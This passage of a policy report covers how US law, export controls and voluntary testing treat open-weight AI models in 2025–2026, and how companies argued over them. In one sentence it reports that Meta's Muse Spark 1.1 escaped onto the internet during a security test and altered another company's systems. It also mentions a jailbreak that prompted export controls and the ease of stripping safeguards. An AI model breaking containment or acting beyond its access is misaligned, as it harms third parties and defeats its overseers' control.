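Critics could fairly object that the White House had asked for leading American open models without offering to pay for them. The president's budget request for 2026 raised NSF's spending on AI by only 3 per cent, according to Briefly's *AI and quantum science take centre stage under Trump*. That is roughly the rate of inflation, though most other subjects at the agency faced cuts. The Ai2 award, including Nvidia's share, is about 2 per cent of the $7 billion that Meta expected to spend on AI chips in 2024.

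The plan could not have contained much money, because Congress decides what agencies spend and an executive document can only direct money that agencies already have. Lambert accepted that the executive branch had few tools, but he valued the signal the plan sent to the rest of government and to companies, which he read as a clear call for more investment in open models. Such signals are easy to send, though, and their effect is hard to measure when companies had their own reasons for their decisions.

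Officials gave a different answer a year later, in guidance on agencies' research budgets for the fiscal year that starts in October 2027. In *Ushering in a New Golden Age of American Innovation*, Kratsios and Vought (2026) told agencies to put public money where industry is unlikely to invest. Russell Vought directs the White House budget office, so this advice has some force. The Genesis Mission, the government's main AI programme for science, is meant to avoid crowding areas of AI research "where private capital is already abundant". Agencies should instead fund scientific models in fields such as fusion and biotechnology, and share them with researchers. They should also expand access to computing and make it easier for students and small teams to apply.

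This is a sensible division of labour for much of science. But the passages on AI for science and on computing do not mention open-weight models, so agencies have to decide for themselves whether it covers general-purpose open models. An official could decline to fund another large language model because private capital for them is abundant. But in the United States most of that capital goes to closed models, and a model published with its data and training code is close to what Kratsios and Vought call work that industry is unlikely to pursue on its own.

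Besides money, NTIA had pointed to skilled staff as a constraint. Lambert and CSET noted that the Action Plan had nothing on immigration. Lambert said it was very hard to lead in AI research when many researchers could not get a visa in time for a conference.

In November 2026, sixteen months after the plan, Republicans on the House homeland security committee and the House select committee on China published a report on why American companies had come to rely on Chinese open-weight models. According to *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026), one of its key recommendations was to kick-start an American ecosystem of open models. Uren thought the report was vague about the security risks of Chinese models but right about this, because American firms would keep turning to China as long as they had no good domestic alternative. The committees presumably did not think the plan's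 "supportive environment" had already provided the kick-start.

### The August 2026 strategy

The White House had a chance to return to the subject on 18 August 2026, when it published its *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026). The law requires such a document after each National Security Strategy, but this was the first under that title since 1995 (Willrich, *White House Releases National Security Science & Technology Strategy*, 2026). An appendix cuts the official list of critical and emerging technologies from 18 areas to 14, according to CADE's *White House revises US critical technology priorities for national security*. Agencies are supposed to give these areas a dedicated place in their research.

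AI and autonomy is one of the 14, with 12 subfields that range from robotics to swarms of cooperating agents. Neither open weights nor open-source AI appears in the 24 pages. Stan pointed out the omission, noting that technologies such as digital assets and brain-computer interfaces did make the list.

The omission of open weights from the appendix is weaker evidence of a policy change than it looks. The appendix lists technologies, and open weights are a way of distributing one of them. One listed subfield, "foundation models", covers both open and closed models. Officials also wrote that the subfields illustrate each area and "are not meant to be comprehensive". That caveat doesn't apply to the 14 areas, which were deliberately selected and don't include every technology that matters to national security.

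The strategy's reasoning can be used both for and against open models. Its chapter on resilience calls for agencies to look for single points of failure and build in redundancy, for example by "duplicating a function across systems that do not share the same vulnerabilities". It illustrates this with the nuclear triad of submarines, land-based missiles and bombers, which no single breakthrough can defeat. A supporter of open models could build a good case on this passage, since a downloaded model on an agency's own machines would be a natural backup for a closed service. But the strategy also has a chapter on protecting American technology from theft and diversion, and a passage on keeping foreign adversaries out of critical systems. Publishing weights gives the technology to everyone, including adversaries, and an agency that installed a Chinese open model would at least face difficult questions.

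The White House left these tensions to later, more detailed plans for the technologies on the list, which OSTP and the National Security Council are to coordinate, with no date given. Each plan should account for competitors' moves, so an AI plan would almost certainly have to address Chinese open-weight models. This commitment is separate from the R&D plan promised in 2025, although one document might serve for both. Officials had left open models out of their voluntary scheme for testing advanced AI before release but might add them later, according to Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026).

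### The Open-Source AI Leadership Act

Congress took up the idea of a supportive environment a few days after the strategy came out. On 27 August, Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, introduced H.R. 10152, the Open-Source AI Leadership Act (PolicySoup, *H.R. 10152 (119th) Congressional Activities*, 2026). The bill would direct the secretary of commerce to support the adoption and use of American open AI models.

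The bill relies on the term "qualified open model", which means a model that US persons have developed and made available, according to the summary in *Rep. Gabe Evans' Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, 2026). The definition excludes any model that a "covered nation", or an entity under its control, has developed or made available. In US law, "covered nation" usually refers to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

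The test described there depends on the developer's nationality. Kimi K3 fails it, as does any model from the French company Mistral. Because France is not an adversary, a Mistral model would belong to neither of the bill's two groups. Models with mixed origins are harder to classify. Uren reports that Anysphere, the American company behind the coding tool Cursor, built its own closed coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. If an American firm did the same and published the resulting model, officials would have to decide whether US persons had "developed" it. This problem would probably arise early, since building on Chinese weights is common.

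The Commerce Department would have two sets of duties. To promote American models, it would identify what stops people from using them, coordinate with companies and start-ups, and develop policies to help them compete at home and abroad. To expose the risks of adversaries' models, it would assess:

- threats to Americans' personal and proprietary information;
- the security of the supply chain;
- accuracy and censorship;
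- safeguards against misuse;
- dangers involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or other national security capabilities.

It would publish the findings, together with a comparison of foreign and American models on adoption, cost, capability and performance.

The comparison would be useful because policymakers constantly argue about how far American open models lag and rarely have official figures. The risk assessment, however, is lopsided. Censorship is a fair question to ask of Chinese models in particular, but people can train the refusals out of an American open model just as easily as a Chinese one, and anyone trying to make a weapon would not care where the model came from. A public study that covered only adversaries' models would leave out part of the baseline for judging marginal risk, and it would reveal little about the risks of the models the department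 was promoting.

The Chinese state newspaper Global Times makes a related complaint in *Geopolitics can't give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*, accusing Congress of double standards for promoting American open models while publicising the risks of foreign ones. Its editors have an obvious interest in the matter and don't discuss whether the risks are real.

As its sponsor describes it, the bill would not require any developer to publish a model, and his summary mentions no new money for those who do. According to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, its subcommittee on commerce, manufacturing and trade took up the bill on 1 September, five days after its introduction, and forwarded it to the full committee by voice vote. A voice vote doesn't record individual positions and usually means that nobody objected strongly. The bill is still at an early stage, and it will lapse unless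 both chambers pass it by 3 January 2027, when this Congress ends. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will have majorities in both the next House and Senate, so a new sponsor and new committee chairs might have to start again. Help for American open models has drawn support from both parties, and the idea could survive the change of majority even if this bill does not.

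### China and the European Union

Chinese policy also encourages openness, but gives institutions more specific instructions. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued guidelines called "AI Plus" for spreading AI through the economy. They call for support for open-source communities and for projects with international influence, and encourage universities to count open-source contributions towards students' credits and staff members' achievements. This incentive reaches people who write code and publish models, whereas the American actions mostly concern computing power. The guidelines let firms such as Alibaba and Moonshot choose whether to publish their best models, within whatever limits the state sets.

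The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of general-purpose models to write technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. It exempts them if they publish the weights, along with information on the model's architecture and use, under a free and open-source licence. The licence must let people use, modify and redistribute the model, so K3's special terms for large hosting companies would probably disqualify it. The exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the law presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. That is a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order, and frontier models are well above it. The exemption therefore gives European developers much more reason to publish mid-sized models than leading ones.

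European law comes closer to an openness mandate in its rules on training data. Every provider of a general-purpose model, open or closed, must publish a summary of the content it used for training. California's AB 2013 places a similar requirement on developers. Saxena reports that the federal package Obernolte is steering through Congress would override AB 2013 for three years, or longer if Congress renewed the measure.

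## How export rules, pre-release testing and procurement treat published weights

The Action Plan was not binding, but other federal rules are. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used one to force two of Anthropic's closed models off the market. Open models have mostly stayed outside such rules, partly because export law does not restrict published information and partly because the White House decided in August 2026 not to test them before release. Officials worried about Chinese open models have discussed sanctions, disclosure rules and bans, but by mid-November had imposed none of these on private companies.

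### Why export law stops at publication

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the main system of export controls on items with both civilian and military uses. Under its Export Administration Regulations, a company may need a licence to send a controlled chip, program or technical document abroad. It may also need one to show the document to a foreign engineer in California, because the regulations treat that as an export to the engineer's home country, known as a deemed export.

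US export controls don't cover published material. Software or technology counts as published once somebody has made it available to the public without restrictions on sharing it further, and posting it on a public website is enough. A company may need a licence to email a confidential design to Shanghai, but not to email a page from a textbook. One practical reason is that a licence requirement can't stop a foreign laboratory from reading what is already online.

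Developers in the United States are allowed to put model weights online mostly because of the Constitution. Courts call a requirement to get government permission before publishing a prior restraint, and they rarely allow one. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged rules that required a licence to post encryption code, and a federal appeals panel sided with him in 1999. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules soon afterwards.

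The Commerce Department still controls some published encryption software, so it could in principle write a similar rule for published model weights and defend it in court, though the outcome would be hard to predict. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech but still recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system.

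On 13 January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which dealt mostly with how many advanced AI chips each country could buy. The rule also created the first export control on model weights. It covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in Biden's reporting requirement, and did not restrict published weights. An American developer would have needed a licence to store the controlled weights on a server in many countries.

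The rule exempted published weights, however much training they had taken. Commerce also exempted closed models that were no more powerful than the best open ones, since controlling them would have achieved little. Each stronger open release would therefore have exempted some closed models as well. As written, the rule required a company to get a licence before sending its weights to a data centre in India, but not before posting them online for anyone to download. Few companies would have published a leading model to avoid the licence requirement, because they would have been giving away their product. Officials mainly wanted to keep valuable weights out of places where a rival state could steal them.

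Companies had until May 2025 to comply. Two days before the deadline, Trump's Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official, said on ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* in June 2026 that the administration was still not enforcing the Biden-era controls on models.

Writers in Just Security have argued against extending export controls to open models at all. They expect that partial limits on public information would leak, disrupt innovation and weaken American influence. They would rather have officials assess each model's risks and use that assessment to decide how openly it should be released. But someone would need the authority to act on the assessment before publication, and current export law doesn't clearly give Commerce that authority.

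### Executive Order 14409

In April 2026 Anthropic warned that a model called Mythos was adept at finding software vulnerabilities, and strictly limited who could use it. The warning sped up work that led to Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* sets out a voluntary procedure for "covered frontier models":

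- Agencies develop a classified benchmark of how good AI models are at cyber operations, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) determines which models are capable enough to count as covered.
- A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies.
- If it does, the developer can give officials access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
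- The government and the developer choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure can use the model to strengthen their defences early.

This procedure is the same whether or not the developer plans to publish the weights. Trump also specified that the section does not authorise any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permit for developing, publishing or releasing new models.

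The Congressional Research Service said the scheme could miss dangerous models if major developers declined to take part, officials defined covered models too narrowly, or 30 days was too short to find the risks. The order also provided no new funding.

Developers of open models were, however, included in another part of the order, a clearinghouse where AI companies and essential services share the software vulnerabilities they find. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said the group included open-source developers but did not name them, according to Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026).

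### The June letter to Anthropic

Ten days after Trump signed the order, Commerce used different powers to restrict access to two Anthropic models. On Friday 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the Bureau of Industry and Security sent the company a private letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, could have access to Fable 5 or a related model, Mythos 5. The apparent trigger was a jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's safeguards, which Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had reportedly raised with the administration the day before. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic had about 90 minutes' notice and no workable way to sort users by nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone.

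Commerce usually controls exports by publishing a rule in the Federal Register that applies to everybody. It can also inform a single company that a particular export needs a licence, as it did in the June letter, according to Harvard Law Review. This method is fast and needs no public notice. According to The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, nothing about the episode ever appeared in the Federal Register.

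A second letter on 26 June exempted certain trusted partners, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July with additional safeguards. The White House lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to guardrails against misuse of Fable's cyber abilities, according to PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems*. Mythos 5 returned only partly, and later in July the National Law Review described it as still limited to approved American institutions.

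Lawfare called the Anthropic case the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model, while McGuire counts the Diffusion Rule as an earlier case. Both descriptions are defensible, because Commerce wrote a control on models in January 2025 but did not make a company comply with one until June 2026. The Diffusion Rule covered copies of the weights, whereas Anthropic's weights never left its control and Commerce treated use of the model as the export. Lawyers disagree about whether use counts as an export. Harvard Law Review asks whether a provider has exported anything when someone abroad types a question and gets a reply.

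Even if courts accepted the theory, it would not cover people who run an open model themselves, because the developer sends them nothing when they use it. If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights on the Tuesday, Commerce could still have ordered the company to stop serving foreign customers, but copies downloaded before Friday evening would have kept working. Those copies would still have had the weakness that alarmed the officials, and anyone who held the weights could have chosen not to use the guardrails that Anthropic added in July.

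The episode also gave developers of open models a selling point. On 13 June, the day after the letter, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which it marketed on the promise of access without borders. The model must have been nearly finished by then, so the timing owed much to luck. Z.ai used the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, alter and redistribute the weights.

The government's treatment of OpenAI raised the question of how voluntary the new system was. In late June OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 to a small number of organisations that the White House had approved. When OpenAI announced a wider release in July, a White House official denied that the company had needed clearance. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) quotes the official's statement: "No such permission is required or granted". The official cited the June order as barring mandatory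 licensing. But Trump wrote only that the order's section on frontier models does not authorise licensing, and elsewhere in the order he preserved agencies' existing legal powers. Commerce's power over exports comes from a statute, so the department could still send another letter.

### The August framework and its exemption

Officials previewed the details of the June order's procedure to companies at a White House meeting on 4 August but did not publish the document. People who attended the meeting or heard about it agree that the framework leaves out open models. Three of them told Politico that the vetting would not apply to open-source or open-weight models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), a covered frontier model has to be closed-source, have state-of-the-art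 capabilities and pose national security risks, and nothing in the framework should be read as restricting open models after release. Officials had added the closed-source condition, which was not in the June order.

*White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026), in the Wall Street Journal, reports that the testing exemption covers open models made by US companies. *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, a Bloomberg story carried by The Straits Times, reports that officials had exempted Chinese open-weight models too. The two reports are compatible, because Ramkumar also wrote that only makers of closed American models would submit them for testing, which leaves out all Chinese models. A scheme that depends on cooperation was never likely to include Chinese companies anyway. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument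 Advocacy said it "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen" (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, Axios, 2026).

It is less certain how long the exemption will last. CNN's *Open vs. closed* (2026) described open models as excluded "at least for now", but PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) reported that by 13 August the White House was preparing to include powerful open-weight models. "Powerful" implies that the exemption would end at some level of capability, but officials have not made any such level public, and the benchmark behind it would be classified. Even companies with closed models were unsure in August what "state-of-the-art" meant.

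The Daily Signal reported complaints about the secrecy from left and right. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, filed a freedom of information request for the framework, arguing that final agency decisions are public records. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, another think tank, accepted that the government might classify the tests but saw no good reason to hide how the programme worked. The White House had not released the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

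Nvidia and Meta, which both publish weights, reportedly attended the August meeting, but Stan (2026) noted in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A small laboratory that hopes to publish a strong model therefore has to guess whether the exemption will still cover it when training ends.

### Whether the tests should cover open models

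A week after the meeting, Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, argued that the review should include open-weight models. In *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) wrote that publishing weights is a business decision and doesn't change the duty to reduce foreseeable risks before release. He used two Meta models as his example. During a security test, the closed Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet because a testing contractor had misconfigured the contractor's systems, and the model altered another company's internal systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy argued that the newer model shouldn't be exempt from tests because more people would be able to run it.

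The usual objection to testing an open model's safeguards is that users can remove them, sometimes in minutes. MacCarthy answers that fine-tuning or distillation can also defeat the safeguards of closed models. This answer is not very convincing, because the developer of a closed model can monitor how customers use its fine-tuning service and shut it off, and distillation produces a separate model that may be less capable.

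A stronger answer is that the June order was mainly about capability. Evaluators can remove an open model's safeguards and measure how much it would help a hacker. A 30-day head start may also matter more for an open model, because attackers and defenders get the weights on the same day, whereas the developer of a closed model can widen access gradually and correct the model along the way.

NTIA argues that closed models give early warning of what open models will be able to do later. This is a reason to test only closed models, but the argument fails when a developer publishes the weights of a frontier model, or of a model with an unusual speciality that the leading closed models lack. Muse Spark 1.2 might be such a frontier model, depending on how good it turns out to be.

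Exempting open models also leaves the burden of review on companies with closed models. Those that take part have to limit their own employees' access during the review, keep the model in a high-security environment and log everyone who uses it. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank founded by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, wrote that a framework for closed models alone "concentrates the uncertainty" on a handful of companies, TechCentral.ie reported. The exemption might give companies a small incentive to publish a model, although it would hardly outweigh the lost sales.

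MacCarthy accepts that tests would achieve little unless the government could ban a model that failed. He quotes the journalist Tony Peng, who thinks a ban would stop only legitimate American companies and researchers, because copies spread around the world within minutes. MacCarthy replies that people must either get the weights from somewhere, usually a site such as Hugging Face, or rent a copy from a cloud company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and that all of these companies are subject to American law. He says a ban would push the model into the same underground markets as stolen credit cards.

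MacCarthy is probably right about ordinary businesses, but the people a ban most needs to stop are the ones most willing to use a model in secret. A ban would be somewhat easier to enforce on Kimi K3, which needs expensive servers that are harder to hide, than on a small model that a criminal can run on a single computer. For copies held abroad, MacCarthy relies on cooperation with China, which he thinks would come more easily if the United States required all models, open and closed, to be tested before entering its market.

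Since August the White House has also sought commitments from companies instead of rules for particular kinds of model. On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord with Trump, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). Each company promised internal controls, a team to check that they work, an external auditor and an independent board committee. The accord has no penalties. It includes Meta and Nvidia, but its terms include monitoring during deployment, which a developer can't do for copies on other people's machines. On 3 December the signatories agreed to have their teams and auditors in place by the end of the month and their minimum standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

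If officials did extend testing to open models, they would need staff to do it. The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, published evaluations of several Chinese open models in 2026 and judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. But Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported on 8 November that the centre, since renamed CAISSI, had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent director. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Officials had also asked its staff to report informally to the White House. The halt in publishing matters more because the government declines to test open models before release, which increases the need for good public tests afterwards.

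### What officials could do about Chinese open models

Controlling the use of AI is easiest for government agencies on their own devices. In early 2025, civilian agencies including NASA and the Commerce Department barred staff from using the Chinese company DeepSeek's products on government devices. The main worry was that DeepSeek's app and website send what users type to servers in China. A downloaded copy of the model on an agency's own server sends nothing to DeepSeek, but it might still be insecure or biased, which testing can check.

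A ban on one company's products also leaves other Chinese models available. Reuters reported in September 2026 that a federal website was using an Alibaba model to help the public search proposed regulations, even though the FBI had accused the developer of copying Anthropic's technology. Either nobody had checked where the model came from, or no rule barred the website from using it.

Private companies are harder to influence. Reuters reported in November, citing three people, that the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed making American companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. Reuters could not establish whether the plan was gaining support or would become a formal rule. Airbnb is the leading example of a company that uses Chinese models. Its customer service agent uses Alibaba's Qwen. Airbnb says it relies overwhelmingly on American models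 and runs the few Chinese ones only through approved American providers, which keep the data separate.

Disclosure would reach copies already inside companies, because the duty falls on the user. It would also be fairly cheap. But officials would have to define a Chinese model, which raises the same problem of mixed origins as H.R. 10152. A Cursor customer, for example, would have to find out that the tool's coding model was built on Kimi before disclosing it, and many firms don't know what the models inside the software they buy were built on. A narrow definition would miss most of this use, and a broad one might produce so many notices that nobody read them.

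Sanctions are a stronger option. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that the administration could sanction Chinese AI companies found to have stolen American intellectual property through distillation. Sanctions normally forbid Americans to do business with the target, so their effect on an open model would depend on its licence. The larger cloud companies need a separate agreement with Moonshot to sell access to K3, and sanctions would make that agreement unlawful. GLM-5.2 needs no such agreement because its MIT licence lets anyone host it. Sanctions would therefore do more to limit hosting of models with restrictive licences, which would give developers who expect sanctions a reason to choose permissive ones.

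Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work on open-weight models if they are applied at the right chokepoints. Hosting, distribution and training are the obvious candidates, since few firms can do any of these at scale without American chips or cloud services.

The measures under discussion would do quite different things to new and existing copies.

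| Measure | Position in late 2026 | Effect on new downloads | Effect on copies already downloaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on government devices | Some agencies have barred DeepSeek | Stops them on agency machines | Agencies can delete them, but may miss models built on DeepSeek under another name |
| Public disclosure by companies | Under discussion | Discourages firms that fear bad publicity | Firms keep them but have to admit it |
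| Sanctions on the developer | Threatened | Cuts off updates and paid services; downloads may continue from other sites | Internal use of K3 needs no contract, so could continue unless officials banned it as well |
| Ban on hosting and distribution | Some officials have considered restrictions | Removes the model from American sites and clouds | Private copies still run on private machines |
| Ban on all use | Proposed in general terms | Makes them unlawful | Makes them unlawful too, but officials would need inspections or informers to find them |

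A hosting ban would help mainly with large models, which few firms can run themselves. It would have almost no effect on a small model saved on an engineer's laptop. Only a ban on use would cover every copy, but it would be the hardest measure to defend if courts decided that weights are speech. In *Where the Weight Lies*, Meyers (2026) asks whether such a ban could even be implemented.

China could restrict the same models from its side. In October 2026 Beijing proposed new export controls that raised fears for its open models. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, read the proposal as a sign that the government could cut off the supply but was not yet doing so. Chinese officials can stop Alibaba from publishing its next model, but like American officials, they can't recall models that foreign companies already have, such as Alibaba's Qwen. Those companies would still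 lose access to improved versions, and at the present pace a model that nobody updates becomes less useful within months.

### Proposals for a federal safety law

So far, the government can stop an American company from serving a closed model to foreigners, but it has no settled way to stop anyone from publishing an open one. Rasser complained in August that the country lacked a predictable process, set out in law, for evaluating frontier models. Some members of Congress want to create one. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, co-sponsors the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would put oversight of frontier AI under a civilian-led federal framework. She told Fortune (2026) that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". The Congressional Research Service also lists H.R. 6356, which would require tests of certain AI models before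 deployment, and a discussion draft of a Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would set out transparency, assessment and security testing for frontier models.

Bessent has proposed an independent regulator modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves under government supervision. Companies would have a significant say in safety reviews. Open-model developers would want to know who sat on the board, since a body run by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would be setting rules for competitors that release their models for free.

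The timing of the duties in any of these laws would matter most to an open developer. Before publishing a model, an open developer can test it, write up the results and let officials examine it, just as a closed developer can. Duties that continue after release, such as monitoring use or shutting a model down in an emergency, would bring back the problem with California's SB 1047. Congress could avoid that problem by limiting open developers' duties to the period before release, though it would have to demand more of them then.

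A law of this kind would also be nearly essential to any sensible openness mandate. A legislature that ordered companies to publish frontier models would presumably want to exempt any that are too dangerous, and somebody would have to decide which ones qualify. The agency with the relevant expertise has no permanent head, and its test results aren't binding. A voluntary scheme would leave the decision to the developer, which could avoid the mandate by declaring its own model unsafe.

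## What companies, researchers and officials have argued, and how their positions moved

Companies have argued publicly about open models since 2024, and nearly all of them have money at stake. Their statements, like the comments NTIA collected, are better evidence of what they want than of the facts, so it helps to know how each company makes money. Several changed their position or practice, often after a competitor's surprising release.

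### Meta's 2024 case and California's SB 1047

In March 2024, during NTIA's consultation, a coalition of civil-society groups argued that open models serve the public interest. Their letter, the Open Source Initiative's *Civil Society Letter on Openness for NTIA Process* (2024), said that open models make research cheaper, let regulators and journalists check AI systems for discrimination, and allow communities that large companies overlook to build their own services.

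That July, Meta made a business case for open models when it published Llama 3.1, whose largest version had 405 billion weights. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, compared open models to Linux, the free operating system that displaced proprietary versions of Unix, and argued that outside scrutiny would make them safer. He said openly that Meta lost little by giving a model away because it did not sell access to models, and that it did not want to depend on a rival's closed AI as its apps depend on Apple's rules for the iPhone. He dismissed the worry that China would copy the models, saying that a state good at espionage could steal closed ones anyway. But Meta's licence required any company with more than 700 million monthly users to ask permission, which affected only its largest rivals.

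That year California state senator Scott Wiener proposed SB 1047, which would have made developers partly responsible for what happened to a model after release. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, and take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or damage of $500 million or more. Wiener amended the bill so that the shutdown duty covered only copies under the developer's control, and so that anyone who spent $10 million or more on fine-tuning a model became responsible for the result. But stripping out a model's safety training costs far less than $10 million, so the original developer would still have been responsible for most altered copies.

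Meta, Google and OpenAI opposed the bill, as did the investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, which back start-ups that build on other companies' models. OpenAI, which did not publish its leading models at the time, argued mainly that such rules should come from Washington. Anthropic asked for changes and, after legislators made many of them, wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. The researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton supported the bill, while Fei-Fei Li of Stanford warned that it would harm academics who rely on open models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings. The veto did not settle how far open developers should be responsible for copies that other people had altered, which was the question that mattered most to them.

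### From DeepSeek R1 to gpt-oss

Until January 2025, the American debate over open models was mostly about whether US models would help China. On 20 January the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 under the permissive MIT licence. R1 roughly matched o1, then OpenAI's leading reasoning model, on maths and coding tests. A week later Nvidia lost about $590 billion of market value in one day, as investors feared that cheaper training would reduce demand for its chips. Sacks claimed there was substantial evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Reddit users that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" on open source, but that some colleagues disagreed and changing its approach was not the company's highest priority.

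OpenAI took a step in that direction on 5 August 2025, about two weeks after the Action Plan came out. It published gpt-oss in two sizes, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. Two days later it released GPT-5, a more capable model, as a closed product. OpenAI had become willing to publish models weaker than its best, which is a smaller change than Altman's remark suggested. The release also brought it new customers. Amazon offered the models on Bedrock, its AI marketplace, which had never carried an OpenAI model, according to a news report that Awesome Capital (2025) reposted.

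Some Democratic senators still wanted to limit American open-weight models. They told Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that this was another way to hold back Chinese AI, and they objected to the Action Plan's support for such models (Axios, 2025). R1 had weakened their case, because Chinese developers were by then publishing strong models themselves.

Meta moved in the opposite direction from OpenAI. In Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, published a week after the Action Plan, Zuckerberg wrote that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". In April 2026 it released Muse Spark as a closed model for its own apps, with a private preview for selected partners. Fortune (2026) judged the release more proprietary than rivals' paid models, though Meta hoped to open later versions. Zuckerberg's 2024 arguments about scrutiny and dependence applied to Muse Spark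 as much as to Llama, so Meta had presumably decided that it now had more to lose by giving its best model away.

### Kimi K3 and the letters of July 2026

By the summer of 2026, supporters of open models expected a crackdown. On 12 July, in *6 months to live for open models*, Lambert (2026) predicted that officials would probably ban or indefinitely delay any open-weight model clearly better than GLM-5.2. He worried that no rich company stood to lose enough from such a rule to fight it, but Nvidia took on that role within two weeks.

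Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. It beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in blind human comparisons of front-end coding, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). Sacks, a former AI czar who still advised the White House, wrote that America was "tying itself in knots" with bans on data centres and a push for federal approval of new models. K3 is weak evidence for this, because the United States had hardly any binding rules on frontier models while Moonshot was training it. His stronger argument was that an American approval process would bind only Americans.

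Other officials focused on how Moonshot had built the model. In an April memo, Kratsios had accused foreign companies of exploiting American models, as O'Brien (2026) reported in *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*. On 22 July he accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5, according to Fox Business' *Nvidia, Microsoft urge US to avoid broad restrictions on open AI models*. A year earlier he had helped write the plan that encouraged open models. The two positions are consistent if the aim is for American models to win, but they left start-ups that used Chinese models unsure what would happen to them.

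Those start-ups sent the first letter, also on 22 July, to Trump, Lutnick and Kratsios. The Little Tech Association, a new trade group, wrote it on behalf of almost 200 companies, including the email service Proton and Y Combinator. According to HSToday's *Startup Founders Urge Trump Not to Shut Off Chinese Open Weight AI*, the group said American leadership requires both "world-leading American open-weight models" and continued access to the open models already available worldwide. It asked for targeted safeguards instead of a broad ban, and argued that banning downloads would not stop Chinese models from spreading.

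Suhail Doshi, who founded the AI company Particle, predicted that a ban on Chinese AI models would make hundreds of companies shut down at once, according to Herald Business' *US startups push back against Trump on Chinese AI ban*. He had a stake in the outcome, and some of those companies could have paid more for an American model. Unnamed sources told Politico that senior officials had discussed Chinese models two days before the letter but had not seriously considered an outright ban. If they were right, the start-ups may have been opposing a measure that was never close to being adopted.

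The second letter appeared on 24 July. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) carries the 25 original signatories, among them Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Hugging Face, Mozilla and the French developer Mistral. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, promoted it in his first post on X. The signatories asked the government to:

- expand access to computing for start-ups and researchers;
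- invest in shared datasets, tools and tests for training and evaluating models;
- avoid "premature restrictions" on open models;
- deal with unlawful copying through targeted laws and contracts, without broad limits on distillation.

They acknowledged that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". They did not mention China, although Moonshot was the reason for the timing.

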